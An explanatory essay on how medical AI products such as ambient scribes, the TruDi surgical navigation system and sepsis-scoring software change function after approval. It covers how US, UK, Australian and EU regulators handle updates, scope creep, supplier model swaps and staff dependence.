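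The review's results came out in October 2026. According to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026), the TGA found about 100 suppliers, received survey answers from 40, and then examined the 12 most widely used scribes. Eight had functions that probably made them medical devices, two were unclear, and two were probably not devices. The result can't be applied to all 100 suppliers, because popular scribes may have more features than obscure ones. But patients are most likely to encounter these 12, and the TGA noted that makers had originally designed many of them for transcription and paperwork.

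In August Tracey Duffy, an official at Australia's regulator, the TGA, told a conference that the agency was moving to compliance action after a year of talks with suppliers (The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026)). She listed "scope creep" and weak monitoring among the problems. A supplier whose update adds a therapeutic function must now remove the function, qualify for an exemption for decision support, or stop selling the scribe until it is registered. The exemption resembles the American one, but exempt software remains a regulated device in Australia, and the supplier has to notify the TGA.

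In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA, NHS England predicts that scribes will start ordering medicines and diagnostic tests. It asks hospital boards to review any change in functionality that might alter a product's legal status. This makes sense if someone at the hospital reads the release notes, because the hospital can then spot a new function when it appears, whereas a regulator may hear of it a year later.

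### AI added to a surgical navigation system

A maker can also add AI to a device that already has a safety record. In February 2026 Reuters reported on TruDi, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning in 2021. Until then the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. From late 2021 to November 2025 it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least ten people were injured.

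Most of the reports alleged that TruDi had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after injuries to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the AI with any injury.

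The reports can't settle the dispute, because the FDA does not verify each one, several may describe the same event, and many events never reach the agency. The database also doesn't show how many operations went well. Reports about TruDi rose from roughly three a year to about 25, but if surgeons were using it nine times as often, the rate per operation would be about the same. Lawsuits and news coverage can prompt people to report events they would once have ignored. Navigation systems without AI can show an instrument in the wrong place too, for example if the patient's head moves after the surgeon has aligned it with the scan.

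Still, a jump of this size is a good reason to investigate. The most useful evidence would be a log of which features were running in each operation. Suppose surgeons used the AI features in 60% of operations. If about 60% of the position errors occurred in those operations, the features would probably not be to blame. If 95% did, the features would be suspect, but someone would still have to check whether surgeons saved them for the most difficult operations.

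The surgeons were also familiar with TruDi before the change. A surgeon who has used a navigation screen safely for three years has little reason to examine it more closely after an update, so trust in the old version may carry over to the new one.

### Users who stretch a tool, and conversations that drift

Users can extend what a product does without any update. Many scribes accept free-text instructions about how a note should look. A doctor might type "add anything I have missed", and the scribe might list a blood clot in the lung as a possibility. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that users may push a scribe beyond its intended purpose in this way without meaning to. NHS England expects suppliers to build in safeguards, particularly if the scribe is not registered as a device.

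A tool's function can grow within a single conversation, even when no one message looks like a change of purpose. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper, as Arnold & Porter describe it, considers tools that begin with general information and become more directive as the exchange continues. For example, a patient might ask a chatbot why an infection makes the heart beat faster, then give their age and temperature a few messages later. By the tenth message, the chatbot might be telling them whether they can wait until morning to get care.

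Short tests are misleading because the chance of a lapse grows with the length of the conversation. Suppose a chatbot oversteps its purpose in 2% of replies. Over 20 replies, the chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, if the replies are independent. They probably aren't, since a user who has already been given advice may ask for more. The FDA would therefore assess realistic conversations as a whole, according to Innolitics, and its proposed benchmarks include attempts to lead a product outside its scope.

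The language models that Weissman and colleagues tested also produced output that went beyond their instructions, but the study did not measure how often patients or doctors acted on such output.

Outputs that nobody intended are hard to classify under the law. The MHRA says that misuse and unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new purpose, but the maker must design the product to behave consistently with its stated one. Both the MHRA and the TGA also consider what a reasonable user would expect from the design. The frequency of unintended outputs ought to matter. If a scribe suggests a diagnosis once in 10,000 notes, that is a fault, but if it does so in every tenth note, suggesting diagnoses is a feature, whatever the manual says. Neither regulator gives a rate at which a fault becomes a feature.

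### When only the users change

The best-known study of what happens to professionals after they start using AI comes from Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four centres that introduced AI to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. To measure how well doctors performed with the AI switched off, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

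Their measure was the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Colonoscopies | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), although each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a large American study from 2014, Corley and colleagues found that each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of later bowel cancer. If that relationship is causal, a six-point drop would raise the risk by about 20%.

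It is less certain that AI caused the drop. The doctors were not randomly assigned to be exposed to AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could be responsible. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between periods of equal length, which suggests that the doctors were busier. Lost skill alone also does not easily explain the last row of the table. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier, although trials usually find that such software raises detection. Perhaps the doctors had lost so much skill that AI could not make up for it. But a heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also lower detection both with and without AI. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, which only partly addresses these other explanations.

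Three months is also too short to show whether the effect would grow, level off or disappear once doctors noticed it. A better study would give AI to some doctors and withhold it from others, then test both groups without AI at intervals. I would treat the Polish result as a serious warning about one skill, not as proof that AI makes doctors worse in general.

Dependence can do harm even where staff keep their skills, because they may check patients less often. Lost skill and less frequent checking both matter more for the patients the software misses than during outages, so a hospital that prepares only for outages would be preparing for the smaller problem. Suppose staff who could once recognise 70% of sepsis cases by themselves can now recognise only 60%. If the software is down 1% of the time, outages affect ten of every 1,000 patients with sepsis, and staff miss one more of them than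 before. If the software also misses 200 of every 1,000 while running normally, staff miss 20 more of those.

### Pre-approved change plans

In the US, the maker of a medical device needs a new clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. The maker decides first whether a change meets that threshold. Companies may want to retrain AI models every few months, so they would have to either keep applying for clearance or stop improving the model.

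The FDA lets a device's maker plan for changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Covington notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, years before Congress authorised them. The sepsis company could use a plan to retrain its model on newer records, if the new version passed agreed tests. But because a plan has to keep the device within its intended use, the company could not use one to turn a score into an automatic prescription.

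Small losses in performance can add up if each version is compared only with the one before it. Suppose the plan allows the share of sepsis cases detected to fall by one percentage point with each update. After ten updates, detection could fall from 80% to 70% even though every update passed. Comparing each version with the original prevents this. Hall Render reports that the FDA is considering using the premarket assessment as the baseline for later changes to generative AI.

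Generative products fit such plans poorly, because their makers may adjust prompts, guardrails or the sources a model searches in ways they could not have specified beforehand. The FDA is therefore considering a range of controls, from having the maker record a change in its own quality system to requiring authorisation before the change. None of these controls would detect that a hospital had started using an unchanged product differently. A plan that tests only the model will also miss a fall in the catch rate, which can happen even when an update makes the model more accurate.

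### European rules on change

In the EU, a device's original risk class also affects how closely anyone checks later changes. For a class III device, the notified body must approve in advance any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For most class IIa and IIb devices, the maker must report substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices. The maker of a class I device judges its own changes. A company that got its sepsis software into a low class through careful wording would therefore face lighter checks on its updates.

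Devices still on sale under certificates from the older directives face stricter rules, and lose their transitional status if the maker significantly changes their design or purpose. Under guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, significant changes include adding a diagnostic feature and replacing a user's input with a closed loop, in which the software acts on its own result. These triggers are sensible, but the rule can also discourage makers from improving old devices, since a better algorithm could mean losing the certificate.

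The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified in advance and that the first assessment covered are exempt, an arrangement similar to the American change plan.

### Who becomes the provider under Article 25?

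Article 25 covers changes by someone other than the original maker. A company or hospital becomes the provider, with all the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If a reseller configures a general chatbot to detect sepsis and sells it to hospitals as a class IIb device, the reseller becomes responsible for its safety, and the chatbot's developer is no longer the provider of that system.

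The reseller can hardly do this without information from the developer. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 sets out what the developer must provide, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the developer is exempt if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to do that. The 2024 text already contained a similar exemption, but the amendment gave developers more reason to use it by making the duty to cooperate more demanding.

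The exemption is defensible because the developer of a writing assistant should not have to support every medical use that somebody invents, and a reseller that can't obtain the documents may have to give up, which protects patients. The exemption works less well when nobody formally converts a tool to medical use. If nurses paste blood results into the chatbot, the developer can point to its terms, and there is no reseller to hold responsible.

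Article 25 also does little to address growing dependence. If night staff stop checking patients who have no coloured mark, they have not changed the provider's stated purpose for the system.

### When a supplier updates the model

A product can also change because of a company the hospital has never dealt with. Many scribes and chatbots send requests to a language model run by another firm, which may replace the model while the product's name, screen and version number stay the same. The FDA holds the device maker responsible for the finished product, but Hall Render points out that the maker may know little about the model's training, limits or updates.

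Innolitics advises makers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. In 2024 it also suggested rerunning a standard test every night to catch changes the supplier had not announced. The test works best if it compares individual answers. Suppose a product normally gets ten of 1,000 test cases wrong, and after an update it gets 15 wrong. Chance could explain a difference that small between two separate samples, but if both versions are tested on the same 1,000 cases, the maker can see which answers changed. To tell whether the update caused those changes, the maker needs to have run the old version often enough to know how much its answers vary without an update.

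Detecting the change is only useful if the maker can respond to it. The supplier may have retired the old model by the time the maker wants to return to it. The EU amendment requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on information and technical access, but it does not expressly mention notice of updates. In the US, the FDA has suggested a confidential file in which suppliers could describe their models and commit to announcing changes. The file would be voluntary, and suppliers have limited reason to disclose much. Hospitals also have some bargaining power, and NHS England tells them to secure contractual rights that apply when a supplier updates its model.

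### From a coloured mark to automatic orders

The sepsis software could go through all of these changes in a few years. The table shows one possible history, starting from the coloured mark, with a judgement about which steps should trigger reassessment.

| Change | Who makes it | Reassess first? | Sign that it is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns from newer records | Company | Not if it passes planned tests against the original version | Different answers on a fixed set of cases |
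| Staff check patients without a mark less often | Nobody decides it | Yes, as soon as it shows | Longer gaps between checks on unmarked patients |
| The hospital turns the software on for newborns | Hospital | Yes, for those patients | New wards and age groups in the usage log |
| The mark becomes a warning that interrupts | Company | Yes | Warnings per shift, and how soon staff respond |
| The warning opens a filled-in antibiotic order | Company or hospital | Yes | Override rate and time before signature |
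| The order goes to the pharmacy by itself | Company or hospital | Yes, as a new function | Orders that no doctor opened |

The second row deserves the most attention because it is the first point at which the software can delay care by not marking a patient, and no change rule in the US or the EU clearly covers it. It also removes a safeguard the company may have relied on in its risk analysis. If the company assumed that nurses would examine every patient every four hours, and unmarked patients now go seven hours between examinations, its analysis no longer matches practice on the ward.

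The stakes can rise just as quietly when other systems start using the score. A hospital might use it to decide who leaves intensive care or how many nurses a ward gets. A low score can then move a patient away from the people most likely to notice a mistake, even though each link looks like a small piece of IT work. The hospital should therefore keep a list of everything that reads the score automatically, and treat each new entry as a reason to review the function again.

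### Reading the signs

The override rate, the share of suggestions that professionals reject, is easy to count but can mislead, because it can fall either when the software improves or when professionals miss more of its errors. Suppose the software drafts 1,000 antibiotic orders a month, and doctors reject 100 of them at first but only 30 a year later. The software may have improved and now draft only 30 unnecessary orders, of which doctors catch 24, while also rejecting six sound orders by mistake. Or it may still draft 100 unnecessary orders, of which tired or trusting doctors now catch 25, while also rejecting five sound ones. The override rate is 3% in both cases, but doctors catch 80% of the unnecessary orders in the first and 25% in the second.

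Reviewing accepted orders would tell the two cases apart. Six of the 970 accepted orders are unnecessary in the first case, and 75 are in the second. Independent doctors reviewing 100 accepted orders would expect to find about one unnecessary order or none in the first case and about eight in the second.

Time spent reviewing has a similar weakness, because experienced doctors read faster. The average matters less than the share of orders that doctors sign faster than anyone could read them. If reading the reasons for an order takes at least ten seconds and half the signatures come within three seconds, the hospital can't count those signatures as review. Staff who know about this measure might leave the window open longer, so it is better to combine it with a check of the orders themselves.

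Neither measure works for patients the software never flags, since there is nothing to override or sign. For these patients, the hospital can track how often staff examine them and how long a doctor takes to arrive when one gets worse. If staff recognise sepsis much later when the software is down than they did before the hospital bought it, they have come to depend on it, though a few short outages won't provide enough data for a precise estimate.

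A company need only reassess the parts of its assessment that a change affects. If the gap between checks grows, it has to re-examine its assumption about nurses but doesn't have to retest the model on 25,000 patients, and if the hospital adds newborns, it needs evidence about newborns. This answers companies that release updates every month, which will object that constant reassessment would stop them from fixing faults.

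The company usually can't see these signs. The hospital holds the usage logs, the signatures and the records of who became ill, while the company holds the risk analysis that depends on them. NHS England wants hospitals to collect and analyse their own monitoring data independently of the maker, which guards against a maker that would prefer not to find problems. But unless the hospital also sends the results back, the company may keep assuming that a check happens every four hours when the night shift stopped doing it a year ago.
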